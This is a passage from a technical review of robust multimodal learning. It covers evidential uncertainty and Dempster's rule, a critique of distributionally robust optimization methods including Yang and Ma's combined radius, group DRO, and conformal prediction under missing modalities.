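When noise affected all three modalities, both rules almost always predicted "drone". Averaging scored 65.73% and Dempster's rule 63.91%, close to the 63.6% accuracy of always predicting "drone". Switching off modalities with high vacuity cut the Dempster–Shafer model's accuracy from 97.53% to 91.82% under the standard noise. Even on clean data, it left the sound off for more than half of the segments.

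Evidential heads did not improve tracking. On thermal video, replacing the detector's standard head with an evidential one lowered the tracking score from 0.572 to 0.562. The system also marked a drone in 290 of the 1,735 frames that had none, up from 80 with the standard head.

A second tracking test combined colour and infrared video. Its score, MOTA, subtracts missed drones, false detections and identity mix-ups from 100. The original model, which fuses features, reached 64.28 on colour video and 80.74 on infrared. Evidential heads reached 55.91 with averaging and 56.57 with Dempster's rule, in one training run each. Drones were the only class, so the two sensors could not support different classes and the conflict $C$ was always zero. Among confident detections, vacuity scored about 0.82 at ranking errors, compared with 0.87 for the detector's ordinary score.

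These experiments do not show how Dempster's rule would perform with sensors that often contradict each other with high confidence. For sensors that mostly agree, Golovchits and colleagues recommend plain averaging as the default.

### Does vacuity measure lack of knowledge?

Many authors treat vacuity as epistemic uncertainty. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, prove that for a wide class of evidential losses, training pushes the output towards a fixed target that does not depend on the amount of data. In the most common case, where the penalty has a weight $\lambda$ and acts on the whole Dirichlet distribution, the target is

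$$\alpha_k^*(x) = 1 + \frac{\eta_k(x)}{\lambda},$$

where $\eta_k(x)$ is the true probability of class $k$. These probabilities sum to 1, so $S = K + 1/\lambda$, and the ideal vacuity for any familiar input is $K/(K + 1/\lambda)$. With two classes, this is 0.167 for $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.020 for $\lambda = 0.01$. More examples of familiar kitchens should reduce a model's ignorance about kitchens, but the target stays where the designer's choice of $\lambda$ put it. In experiments, Shen and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the size of the training set while the reported epistemic uncertainty barely moved.

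The loss in Trusted Multi-View Classification exempts the correct class from the penalty, so the formula does not give its exact target. But with unlimited data, the output that minimizes this loss for a given input also depends only on the class probabilities and the penalty weight.

Shen and colleagues argue that evidential models are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, closely related to the energy score. If a head computes evidence as $e^{f_k}$ from ordinary scores $f_k$, the vacuity is $K/(K + e^{-E})$, where $E$ is the energy, so vacuity ranks inputs in the same order as energy. The two pictures with energies of −8.17 and −3.17 in the earlier three-class example would have vacuities of 0.0008 and 0.11. Vacuity also fails where energy does, including when ReLU networks are falsely confident far from their training data.

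Their remedy is to train a set of networks on random subsets of the data, then train a single evidential network to reproduce the spread of the set's predictions. This improved the detection of unfamiliar inputs and errors, especially on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. Training takes more computation, but a prediction still needs only one pass. The choice of subsets follows an idea from *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024), which compares evidential outputs with an ideal reference distribution and finds that the two do not match.

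Replies to the critique mostly accept its mathematics but change the claim about what the uncertainty represents. In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) derive evidential training from a generalised form of Bayesian inference, in which evidence acts like a count of imaginary observations. They call the resulting quantity distributional uncertainty, the spread of the class probabilities for a given input under one fixed network. They agree that it does not shrink to zero with unlimited data, because a single network cannot represent uncertainty about its own parameters.

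*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which models how people click on search results, defends evidential learning as a useful heuristic. It stops training early and adds a term that rewards spread-out predictions, to keep the model from collapsing onto a single answer. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) replaces the evidential loss with one derived from possibility theory, and matches or beats earlier methods.

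The dependence on $\lambda$ can bias fusion. Suppose two equally informative sensors disagree, one favouring "kitchen" over "office" by 0.9 to 0.1 and the other favouring "office" by the same margin. If both heads reach the target for the same $\lambda$, Dempster's rule gives a tie. If the first head has $\lambda = 0.1$ and the second 0.01, the second produces ten times as much evidence, and the combined probability of "office" is 0.68. Settings vary widely in practice. The software toolkit *probly* (2026) sets the weight to 1.0 for one image dataset and 0.01 for another. Using the same $\lambda$ for every modality removes this bias, but encoders that overfit to different degrees can still output evidence on different scales. Developers should therefore compare each modality's evidence with its accuracy on held-out data before combining them.

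## Training for the worst case with distributionally robust optimization

Dynamic weights and evidence rules adjust the prediction for each input using uncertainty estimates, which may fail under shift. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) instead changes the training objective to minimize the model's highest expected loss across a set of data distributions chosen in advance.

### The objective and the ambiguity set

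ERM minimises the average loss under the training distribution $P$. DRO minimises

$$\max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the ambiguity set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define this set as a family of distributions consistent with whatever structural or statistical information is available. Often it contains every distribution within a distance $\rho$, the radius, of the training data. A radius of zero gives ERM.

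The choice of distance decides which shifts the set can contain. The chi-square divergence compares probabilities:

$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_P\left[\left(\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)} - 1\right)^2\right].$$

The chi-square divergence is infinite if $Q$ can produce an input that $P$ never produces. In practice $P$ is the training set, so a chi-square ball contains only reweighted versions of that set. Reweighting can make dark pictures more common, but it cannot introduce a kind of blur that no training picture has. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move from one input to another, so a Wasserstein ball also contains versions of the training set with altered inputs.

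### The chi-square formula

Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the loss under $P$, and let $w = q/p$ be the weight that $Q$ puts on each example. These weights average 1, so

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \mu + \mathbb{E}_P[(w-1)(\ell-\mu)] \le \mu + \sqrt{\rho}\,\sigma.$$

The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with $\mathbb{E}_P[(w-1)^2] \le \rho$. The two sides are equal when $w = 1 + \sqrt{\rho}\,(\ell-\mu)/\sigma$, which puts more weight on examples with a high loss. The worst-case risk is therefore

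$$\mu + \sqrt{\rho\,\sigma^2},$$

provided that none of the weights is negative. This requires every loss to be at least $\mu - \sigma/\sqrt{\rho}$. Otherwise the formula is only an upper bound.

Suppose a classifier has a loss of 1 on two pictures out of ten and 0 on the rest, so that $\mu = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 0.4$. With a radius of 0.25, the worst weights are 2 for the two bad pictures and 0.75 for the others, and the worst-case risk is 0.4. With a radius of 4, the weights are 5 and 0, and the risk is 1. With a radius of 9, the formula gives 1.4, which is impossible because no loss exceeds 1.

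Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, derive the formula and the condition on the weights. Their divergence includes a factor of ½, so their formula has an extra 2 under the square root. They also explain that solving the worst-case problem is better than adding the standard deviation to the loss directly, because the worst-case problem is convex if the loss is convex in the parameters, whereas the sum of mean and standard deviation may not be. In their classification experiments, robust training improved results on rare classes and made results on common ones slightly worse.

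For classification accuracy, however, this kind of DRO may change very little. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) study the case where each error has a loss of 1 and each correct answer a loss of 0. They prove that a model with fewer errors on the training distribution also has a lower worst-case error rate, as long as that rate is below 1. Worst-case error therefore cannot favour a model that ordinary accuracy would reject. In the example with radius 0.25, a third error would raise the worst case from 0.40 to 0.53.

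Hu and colleagues show that, for the smooth losses used in training, DRO acts like ERM with a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to outliers. They attribute the problem partly to the ambiguity set, which allows too many kinds of reweighting, and recommend building in assumptions about how the data can shift.

### One radius or several

A multimodal model offers one such assumption, because its sensors may not be equally stable. DRO on joined features uses a single radius $\rho$ for the whole input, so the worst distribution can put the entire shift into any modality. With one radius per modality, the set is

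$$\mathcal{U} = \{Q : D(Q^{(m)}\,\|\,P^{(m)}) \le \rho_m \text{ for every } m\},$$

where $P^{(m)}$ and $Q^{(m)}$ are the distributions of modality $m$ alone. A designer who trusts the camera more than the depth sensor could set radii of 0.1 and 0.4.

These limits do not control how the modalities relate to each other. Suppose two modalities are fair coin flips that are independent in training but always equal in deployment. Each flip is still fair, so both single-modality divergences are zero, but the joint divergence is 1. Separate radii therefore need an additional assumption about dependence.

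Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2023), in *Structured ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization*, assume that the components of the input are independent and combine one Wasserstein ball per component. This takes less data than using one ball for the whole input. For an input with $d$ dimensions and $N$ samples, the radius needed to contain the true distribution shrinks roughly as $N^{-1/d}$ when $d$ is large. With four components of five features each, halving the radius takes about a million times as much data for one joint ball but only 32 times as much for separate balls. Modalities that record the same scene are rarely independent, so this result does not carry over directly to multimodal models.

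### Yang and Ma's combined radius

*Distributionally Robust Multimodal Machine Learning* (Yang and Ma, November 2025) allows the modalities to depend on each other. It assumes that the inputs may shift but $P(y \mid x)$ stays fixed. Each encoder reduces its modality to a single number, and a second function combines these numbers into a prediction. The paper also assumes that the training and deployment distributions share a copula, which describes how the modalities depend on each other once each value is replaced by its percentile. For example, image quality could get worse while this dependence stays the same.

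Encoding a modality cannot increase its divergence, so a limit $\rho_m$ on the raw input also holds for the encoder's output. Write the density ratio of modality $m$ as $1 + \epsilon_m$, where $\epsilon_m$ has mean 0 and a variance of at most $\rho_m$. Let $\gamma_{ij}$ be the correlation between $\epsilon_i$ and $\epsilon_j$. Yang and Ma write the joint density ratio as the product of the separate ones, expand it and drop the higher-order terms. This gives the combined radius

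$$B = \sum_m \rho_m + 2\sum_{i<j} |\gamma_{ij}|\sqrt{\rho_i\rho_j},$$

and the chi-square formula then gives a worst-case risk of $\mu + \sqrt{B}\,\sigma$.

With radii of 0.1 and 0.4 and a correlation of 0.5, the combined radius is $B = 0.5 + 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.7$. If the mean loss is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.4, the worst-case risk is $0.3 + 0.837 \times 0.4 = 0.635$. With zero correlation, $B$ is 0.5 and the worst-case risk is 0.583. The weights are non-negative in both cases because losses cannot be negative.

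The last step takes the worst case over one joint ball of radius $B$. Swapping the two radii leaves $B$ unchanged, and the whole shift in the worst distribution may fall in the modality that the designer limited to 0.1. This is ordinary single-radius DRO on the encoders' outputs, with a new rule for setting the radius.

### Errors in the derivation

The dropped terms matter even for independent modalities. In that case the exact joint divergence is

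$$(1+\rho_1)(1+\rho_2) - 1 = 1.1 \times 1.4 - 1 = 0.54,$$

not 0.50. The gap grows with the number of modalities. For four independent modalities with a radius of 0.5 each, $B$ is 2.0 and the exact value is 4.06. A ball of radius $B$ can therefore leave out distributions that satisfy every single-modality limit.

With dependent modalities, the product itself is generally wrong. Let $F_m$ and $G_m$ be the cumulative distributions of modality $m$ in training and deployment, which turn values into percentiles, and let $c$ be the shared copula density. The joint density ratio is

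$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = \frac{c(G_1(x_1), G_2(x_2))}{c(F_1(x_1), F_2(x_2))}\,(1+\epsilon_1)(1+\epsilon_2).$$

The same value has a different percentile before and after the shift, so the two copula terms do not generally cancel. Any density ratio must average 1 under $P$, but the product averages $1 + \gamma_{12}\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}$, which is 1.1 in the worked example.

The formula's error can be large. If two normally distributed modalities each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5, shifting their means by 0.31 and −0.58 leaves the copula unchanged and gives separate divergences of 0.1 and 0.4. The exact joint divergence is 1.26, but the formula gives 0.67. The modalities normally rise and fall together, so shifting their means in opposite directions produces combinations that were rare in training. If the shifts keep their sizes but go in the same direction, the exact value is 0.40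 and the formula gives 0.69.

Yang and Ma's simulation doesn't show this difference because it averages over shifts in all directions. The mean divergence in 200 trials was 0.875 at zero correlation, 1.229 at a correlation of 0.3 and 4.499 at 0.6, which they interpret as evidence that correlation magnifies shifts. But the theoretical mean for their set-up is infinite at 0.6, so the 4.499 mostly reflects a few extreme draws.

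Another error makes the risk too high. The weights in Yang and Ma's proof depend on the label, but when only the inputs shift, the probability of each label given an input should stay fixed. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, show that the worst case under such a shift depends on the average loss for each input, and that using the full loss is often too cautious. If half of the loss variance in the example came from randomness in the labels, the risk at a radius of 0.7 would be 0.537 instead of 0.635. The two errors work in opposite directions, so the published formula is not a reliable upper or lower bound.

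### The bounds and the computing cost

Yang and Ma's main bound concerns how accurately a sample of $N$ examples estimates the worst-case risk. Let $r$ be the true value, $\hat r$ the estimate and $M$ the largest possible loss. With probability at least $1 - 2e^{-t}$,

$$|\hat r - r| \le M\sqrt{\frac{2Bt}{N}} + M\sqrt{\frac{t}{2N}} + \frac{C\sqrt{B}}{N},$$

where $C$ is a constant. With 10,000 examples, $M = 1$, $t = 3$ and $B = 0.7$, the first two terms sum to 0.033. The stated probability is 90%, but the proof combines two events that can each fail with probability $2e^{-t}$, which guarantees only 80%. Yang and Ma present the bound as a limit on how far performance can degrade in a hospital. It can serve as one only if the hospital's new data lie within the ambiguity set, which the bound does not test.

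A second bound covers a change to one encoder, such as compressing it to save memory. Apart from sampling error, the worst-case risk changes by at most a constant times $\mathbb{E}|\Delta| + \sqrt{B}\,\mathrm{sd}(|\Delta|)$, where $\Delta$ is the change in the encoder's output. If $|\Delta|$ averages 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.02, this expression is 0.067. The paper also proves a lower limit, proportional to $1/N$, on the error of any estimate. This limit is far below the main bound, which shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{N}$, and does not include the radii or the correlations.

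The complexity results concern only computation, and reducing it does not make the model more robust. For linear least squares on $D$ joined features, computation grows as $ND^2 + D^3$. Fitting each modality separately and then combining the $K$ outputs takes about $\sum_m (Nd_m^2 + d_m^3) + NK^2 + K^3$, where $d_m$ is the number of features in modality $m$. With 10,000 examples and four modalities of 100 features, separate fitting takes about a quarter of the computation, but separate linear fits cannot learn interactions such as the exclusive-or. With gradient training, the separate design takes slightly more computation in total, though the encoders can run in parallel.

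### The Wasserstein variant

Yang and Ma also derive a combined radius for the Wasserstein distance. They go from $P$ to a version of $P$ with independent modalities, from there to an independent version of $Q$, and finally to $Q$ itself. The triangle inequality gives

$$B_W = \Delta_P + \Big(\sum_m \rho_m^p\Big)^{1/p} + \Delta_Q,$$

where $\Delta_P$ and $\Delta_Q$ are the distances of $P$ and $Q$ from their independent versions and $p$ is the order of the Wasserstein distance. For a linear predictor with coefficients $\theta$ and a suitable loss, worst-case training then amounts to adding the penalty $B_W\lVert\theta\rVert$, which discourages strong reactions to small changes in the features.

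This version avoids the faulty density ratio, but it can be very loose. If nothing shifts, every $\rho_m$ is zero and $P = Q$, but $B_W$ is still $2\Delta_P$, so strongly related modalities get a heavy penalty. $\Delta_Q$ also depends on the deployment distribution, which is unknown during training.

### Yang and Ma's experiments

The simulation has four modalities of five numbers each. The last three are noisy copies of the first, scaled by 0.7. The target is the sum of all the numbers, plus 10 if the first modality's average is above 1 or minus 10 if it is below −1. At test time, every number in the first modality is higher by 1.5 on average, which also shifts the copies.

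| Radius | All data, ordinary training | All data, DRO | Minority subgroup, ordinary training | Minority subgroup, DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 4.990 | 4.230 | 5.521 | 4.603 |
| 0.5 | 4.651 | 3.708 | 5.103 | 3.984 |
| 1.2 | 5.124 | 3.825 | 5.676 | 4.134 |
| 2.0 | 5.060 | 3.570 | 5.577 | 3.822 |

DRO reduced the error at every radius, by 15% to 29% on all data. Ordinary training does not use the radius, so the differences within its columns reflect variation between runs. The theory cannot explain the improvement, because the shift is far outside the ambiguity set. For this shift, the chi-square divergence of the first modality is $e^{11.25} - 1$, or about 77,000, while the largest radius was 2.

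The real datasets were HuffPost news items, sorted into 11 categories, and hospital records with tables, time series, text and images. The hospital tasks were to predict death or discharge within 48 hours. Yang and Ma split both datasets by time and used a radius of 0.5.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, median accuracy | DRO, median accuracy | Standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News | 0.5798 | 0.5853 | 0.0180, 0.0164 |
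| Hospital records | 0.6027 | 0.6148 | 0.0185, 0.0169 |

The gains are about a third and two-thirds of a standard deviation, so the two methods' results overlap heavily. More importantly, the comparison is with non-robust training, so the advantage of per-modality radii is still unproven. Ordinary DRO on joined features might have done equally well. Testing this would require training both versions on the same data with equally well-tuned radii.

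### Group DRO

Group DRO replaces the ball with a list of groups in the training data and minimises the highest average loss of any group:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)].$$

This is equivalent to guarding against every possible mixture of the groups. The groups could be hospitals, cameras, types of corruption or combinations of available sensors. Each example needs a group label during training but not at deployment.

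The two-sensor example shows how much the weights and errors depend on which groups are listed. The table gives the best fixed weights for each choice of groups and the resulting squared errors. As before, the noise variance is 0.5 for a normal sensor and 8 for a noisy one.

| Groups | Weights on A, B | Both normal | B noisy | A noisy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both normal | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
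| Both normal; B noisy | 0.64, 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 3.38 |
| Both normal; B noisy; A noisy | 0.16, 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

If sensor A never fails, including its failure in the list more than doubles the error when B is noisy and raises the error on normal data by more than half. But if A can fail, leaving its failure off the list is far worse.

Large neural networks add a difficulty because they can fit every training example. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so the worst-case objective has almost nothing left to improve. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, using three datasets with misleading shortcuts. In their Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. The other two were CelebA, where the task is to recognise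 hair colour, which is linked to gender, and MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether two sentences agree.

| Dataset and regularisation | Worst-group accuracy, ERM | Worst-group accuracy, group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds, standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| CelebA, standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong weight penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
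| MultiNLI, standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Group DRO worked well once a strong penalty on the weights or early stopping kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Average accuracy dropped only slightly, for example from 94.8% with standard ERM to 93.5% with group DRO on CelebA. The network still generalised less well on small groups, so Sagawa and colleagues suggest adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples, where $C$ is a tuned constant. The added term is ten times as large for a group of 100 examples as for a group of 10,000.

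The test groups were the same as the training groups. *Topology-aware Robust Optimization for Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) argues that the group with the highest loss may not resemble the distributions a model will encounter later. A group may also have a high loss because its labels are noisy, in which case giving it more weight would not help.

### REMIND

Records can be grouped naturally by which modalities they have. If four modalities are each missing 20% of the time, independently, then about 4,100 of 10,000 records will be complete, but only about 64 will have the first modality alone. In *REMIND*, Wu, Shuai and Shen (2026) find that the training gradients of such rare combinations increasingly diverge from the overall gradient, so ordinary training works poorly for these combinations.

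REMIND treats each combination $k$ as a group and updates the group's weight $\lambda_k$ from its average loss $R_k$:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \frac{\lambda_k e^{\gamma R_k}}{\sum_j \lambda_j e^{\gamma R_j}}.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, two equally weighted groups with losses of 0.2 and 0.8 get new weights of 0.35 and 0.65. The model also contains small networks called experts. All combinations share the experts, but each combination can learn its own adjustment to how the model mixes them.

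Wu and colleagues set the radius around the groups to zero because they do not consider out-of-distribution shift. REMIND therefore prepares a model for a different mix of known combinations, but not for a new scanner or a corrupted image. They tested the method on mammograms (EMBED), intensive-care records (MIMIC-IV) and eye examinations (FPRM).

| Dataset | Best competing method | Group DRO with standard experts | REMIND |
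| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EMBED | 79.9% | 78.9% | 80.7% |
| MIMIC-IV | 85.2% | 84.3% | 86.1% |
| FPRM | 81.5% | 81.2% | 83.8% |

DRO contributed little to average accuracy. On EMBED, REMIND reached 80.5% without DRO and 80.0% without the specialised mixing. DRO raised accuracy on two of the four rare combinations and lowered it on the other two. But it raised the lowest accuracy of any combination from 72.7% to 74.0%, which is the purpose of a worst-case objective. The largest gain in the paper is on a rare FPRM combination, where REMIND scored 100% and several other methods scored 66.7%, but such round figures suggest very few test patients.

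Modality dropout is a simpler way to train on rare combinations of modalities, and developers can choose how often each combination appears. It works only for combinations that developers can create by removing inputs from more complete records.

### RiVaT-Fuse and FairFusion

In *RiVaT-Fuse* (Xu, Liu and Liang, 2026), the radius varies from one example to the next. The model grades diabetic eye disease from a retinal photograph and a patient's clinical data. Small networks output an image-reliability score $q$, an uncertainty score $u$ and a score $r$ that mostly measures how complete the clinical data are. The radius is

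$$\rho = 0.05 + 0.2(1-q) + 0.3u + 0.2(1-r).$$

Scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 1 give a radius of 0.10, while scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.47. Training sorts each batch into groups by these scores and computes a robust loss for each group:

$$\eta\bar\rho + \eta\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\eta}\Big).$$

Here $\bar\rho$ is the group's average radius, $n$ is the group's size and $\eta$ is a learned temperature. A low temperature makes the highest losses count more. This expression comes from DRO with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. Training treats the radius as a constant, so the radius can affect the rest of the model only by changing $\eta$.

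| Measure | With robust loss | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disease grade, accuracy | 0.8693 | 0.8437 |
| Disease grade, macro-F1 | 0.5737 | 0.5258 |
| Disease grade, weighted kappa | 0.8472 | 0.8502 |
| Macular edema, AUROC | 0.9628 | 0.9804 |
| Need for referral, AUROC | 0.9315 | 0.9508 |

The robust loss improved two measures of grading and made the other three results worse. These figures come from clean test photographs, one dataset and mainly one training run. The robust loss also had little time to affect the selected model, which comes from epoch 13. The loss starts after eight epochs and takes another 20 to reach its full share of 35%, so on a linear schedule its share at epoch 13 would be about 9%.

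The scores do not reliably measure image quality either. When Xu, Liu and Liang added noise to the photographs, $q$ fell as intended, but $u$ fell too, which on its own would shrink the radius. They state that the method gives no guarantee against arbitrary corruption.

*FairFusion* (Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague, 2025) uses DRO to make college-admission predictions fairer. Its model combines essays with grades, test scores and demographic data. A Wasserstein penalty at the fusion layer limits how sharply the output can change, and a second output head is trained to keep sensitive attributes from influencing the prediction. The demographic parity gap, the difference in admission rates between groups, fell from 0.3049 to 0.0759 with almost no loss of accuracy. This gap measures fairness, not accuracy under shift, and its drop can't be attributed to the penalty alone because the second head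 was also designed to reduce it.

### Choosing the radius and the groups

A larger radius covers more shifts but can make a model too conservative. Suppose model 1 has a mean loss of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.40, and model 2 has a mean loss of 0.36 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Under the chi-square formula, DRO selects model 1 at radii below 0.16 and model 2 above. If the data never shift, choosing model 2 raises the average loss by 0.06 with no benefit. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) warns that too broad a set can leave a model underfitted, while too narrow a set misses real variation. The analysis in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) supports this. Once the set contains the true target distribution, enlarging it further adds no protection, but the penalty for conservatism keeps growing.

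Some theory sets the radius to cover sampling error, so the radius shrinks as the training set grows. Such a radius is unsuitable for a new camera or hospital, because more data from the old one do not bring the two distributions closer together. Choosing the radius with the lowest loss on ordinary validation data also tends to favour small values, because those data come from the training distribution.

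*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) instead proposes choosing the radius based on how often the computed worst-case value is at least as high as the average loss on test batches. It solves the problem again for each candidate radius and checks this frequency. For a multimodal model, the test batches should come from domains left out of training, such as a separate hospital. Even then, the check covers only the kinds of shift in those batches.

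Groups are often easier to choose than radii because developers can list known failures, such as a missing scan or a noisy microphone. Each group needs enough examples to estimate its loss, so developers may have to merge very rare combinations. They should keep a group only if the failure is plausible in use, since the two-sensor example shows how much harm an unnecessary group can do.

*ODP-Bench* (2025) criticises DRO as too pessimistic and adds that no current method for out-of-distribution generalisation has clearly improved on ERM. Sagawa and colleagues' results do not contradict this, because their test groups were known during training. The evidence for DRO is strongest in that setting and still weak for unfamiliar shifts in multimodal data. A fair test would train ERM and DRO on the same corrupted and incomplete examples, tune them equally, and report the accuracy of each group as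 well as the average.

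## Handling missing and changed inputs after deployment

Robust training prepares a model for conditions its developers can list in advance. After deployment, sensors may drop out or change, and the new data has no labels. The system can keep the model fixed and report more uncertainty, or adjust the model using the unlabelled inputs.

### Prediction sets from calibration data

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the correct one at a chosen rate. The split version needs a trained classifier and some labelled calibration cases that played no part in training. Each calibration case gets a score such as $s(x,y) = 1 - p_y(x)$, which is high when the classifier gave the correct label a low probability. For $n$ cases and a target error rate $\alpha$, the threshold $q$ is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest score. The prediction set for a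 new input is

$$C(x) = \{y : s(x,y) \le q\}.$$

With 99 cases and a 10% error target, $q$ is the 90th smallest score, because $(99 + 1) \times 0.9 = 90$. If $q$ is 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A scene with probabilities of 0.6 for kitchen, 0.35 for office and 0.05 for classroom gets the set {kitchen, office}.

The method assumes exchangeability: reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) explains the resulting guarantee by ranking. The new case's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, and it falls within the threshold if it ranks among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, though its sets will be larger. *E-Values Expand the Scope of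 Conformal Prediction* (2025) adds an upper limit on coverage of $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$, or 91% here, if no scores are tied. With eight or fewer calibration cases, the required rank exceeds the number of calibration scores, so the threshold is infinite and every label enters the set.

The 90% coverage is an average over all inputs, so if a fifth of them are recorded at night, coverage could be 95% by day and 70% by night. Coverage also varies with the calibration sample, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points for a sample of 99 cases.

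### One threshold for each pattern of modalities

A missing modality changes the distribution of the scores. Suppose the threshold set on complete inputs is 0.7. If the correct label's score exceeds 0.7 on 30% of the inputs without a depth map, the prediction set contains the correct label for only 70% of those inputs. Coverage can also be higher than intended, when the missing input flattens the probabilities and more labels enter the set.

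Alireza Moayedikia, in *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities*, calibrates each pattern of available modalities separately. The underlying model uses bottleneck tokens, modality dropout and evidential heads. After training, Moayedikia sorts the calibration cases by their pattern $s$ and computes a threshold $q_s$ for each, an approach known as Mondrian conformal prediction. If calibration and test cases with the same pattern are exchangeable, then

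$$P(Y \in C(X) \mid S = s) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

for every pattern with at least one modality.

The table compares this method with a single threshold at a target of 90%. AVMNIST pairs images of digits with spoken digits, CMU-MOSEI has seven levels of sentiment, and UR-FUNNY asks whether part of a talk is humorous. The tests removed modalities at random, with every pattern of missing modalities equally common.

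| Dataset | Single threshold: complete inputs | Single threshold: incomplete inputs | Per pattern: complete inputs | Per pattern: incomplete inputs | Average set size, single and per pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AVMNIST | 89.3% | 66.7% | 89.3% | 88.9% | 1.79, 5.65 of 10 labels |
| CMU-MOSEI | 87.9% | 94.3% | 88.6% | 89.6% | 4.55, 4.72 of 7 labels |
| UR-FUNNY | 90.2% | 95.1% | 90.7% | 90.1% | 1.83, 1.72 of 2 labels |

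Coverage stayed between 88.1% and 90.7% on all seven patterns of CMU-MOSEI, and between 87.7% and 92.2% on UR-FUNNY, so the averages did not hide a failure on any one pattern. On AVMNIST, maintaining coverage required a prediction set containing more than half of the digits.

The comparison exaggerates the weakness of a single threshold. Its overall coverage on AVMNIST was 74.2%, but by the ranking argument, one fitted to the same mixture of patterns as the test data would have reached about 90%, even if unevenly. The baseline's threshold was therefore probably fitted on complete inputs. The baseline also used ordinary softmax probabilities instead of evidential ones, so the difference in set sizes can't be attributed to separate thresholds alone.

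Moayedikia's score is $1 - p_y + \lambda u$, where $u$ is the vacuity and $\lambda$ a tuned weight. Vacuity raises the scores of all labels, so a label needs a higher probability to enter the set. With a threshold of 0.8 and $\lambda = 0.5$, the required probability is 0.25 when the vacuity is 0.1 and 0.45 when it is 0.5. For the same probabilities, the input with less evidence gets the smaller set. Coverage is still valid on average, because the guarantee holds for any fixed score, but within a pattern the vacuity term works against the aim of giving uncertain inputs larger sets.

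Each head's vacuity is also meant to show which missing modality matters. On UR-FUNNY, average combined vacuity was at most 0.092 when text was present and at least 0.189 when it was absent, which fits the importance of words in humour. But on CMU-MOSEI, text alone was as accurate as all three modalities (45.3%), even though its vacuity was higher (0.242 compared with 0.173). Dempster's rule lowers vacuity as it adds sources, whether or not they improve the answer.

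### The limits of per-pattern calibration

Moayedikia recommends about 100 calibration cases per pattern. Four modalities have 15 possible patterns, which require about 1,500 labelled cases. Five modalities require about 3,100. Rare patterns require more data collection. In the earlier example of four modalities that are each missing 20% of the time, developers would need about 15,600 records to find 100 with only the first modality present. Similar patterns can share a threshold, but the guarantee then applies only to the group as a whole.

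Developers can create more calibration cases by hiding modalities in complete records. *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (2023) proves that a method of this kind is valid for each pattern of missing values if values are missing completely at random, meaning that their absence is unrelated to the inputs and the label. Hospital data often violate this condition. If doctors order a PET scan only when they suspect disease, patients without one are healthier than the patients whose scans the developers hide. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2025) removes the assumption by filling in the missing calibration values, applying the new case's pattern and reweighting the scores. *Beyond Imputation* (2026) warns that exact validity for every pattern can make prediction sets too large to be informative.

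None of this covers a modality that is present but newly corrupted. A camera producing blurred images still counts as available, so the system applies the threshold for clear images. Let $\Delta$ be the total-variation distance between calibration and deployment data within a pattern, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The guaranteed coverage falls to $1-\alpha-\Delta$, so a distance of 0.3 reduces it from 90% to 60%. Moayedikia quotes this bound but does not test any such shift.

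### How lowering entropy can reinforce the wrong modality

Test-time adaptation updates a trained model using the unlabelled inputs it receives. Tent, an early method, computes the average entropy of the model's predictions on each batch and takes one gradient step to reduce it. The step usually changes only the normalisation layers, which rescale features inside the network. The updated model then handles the next batch.

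The entropy loss does not depend on the correct answer. With two classes, let $z$ be the score difference between them and $p$ the probability of the first. The gradient is

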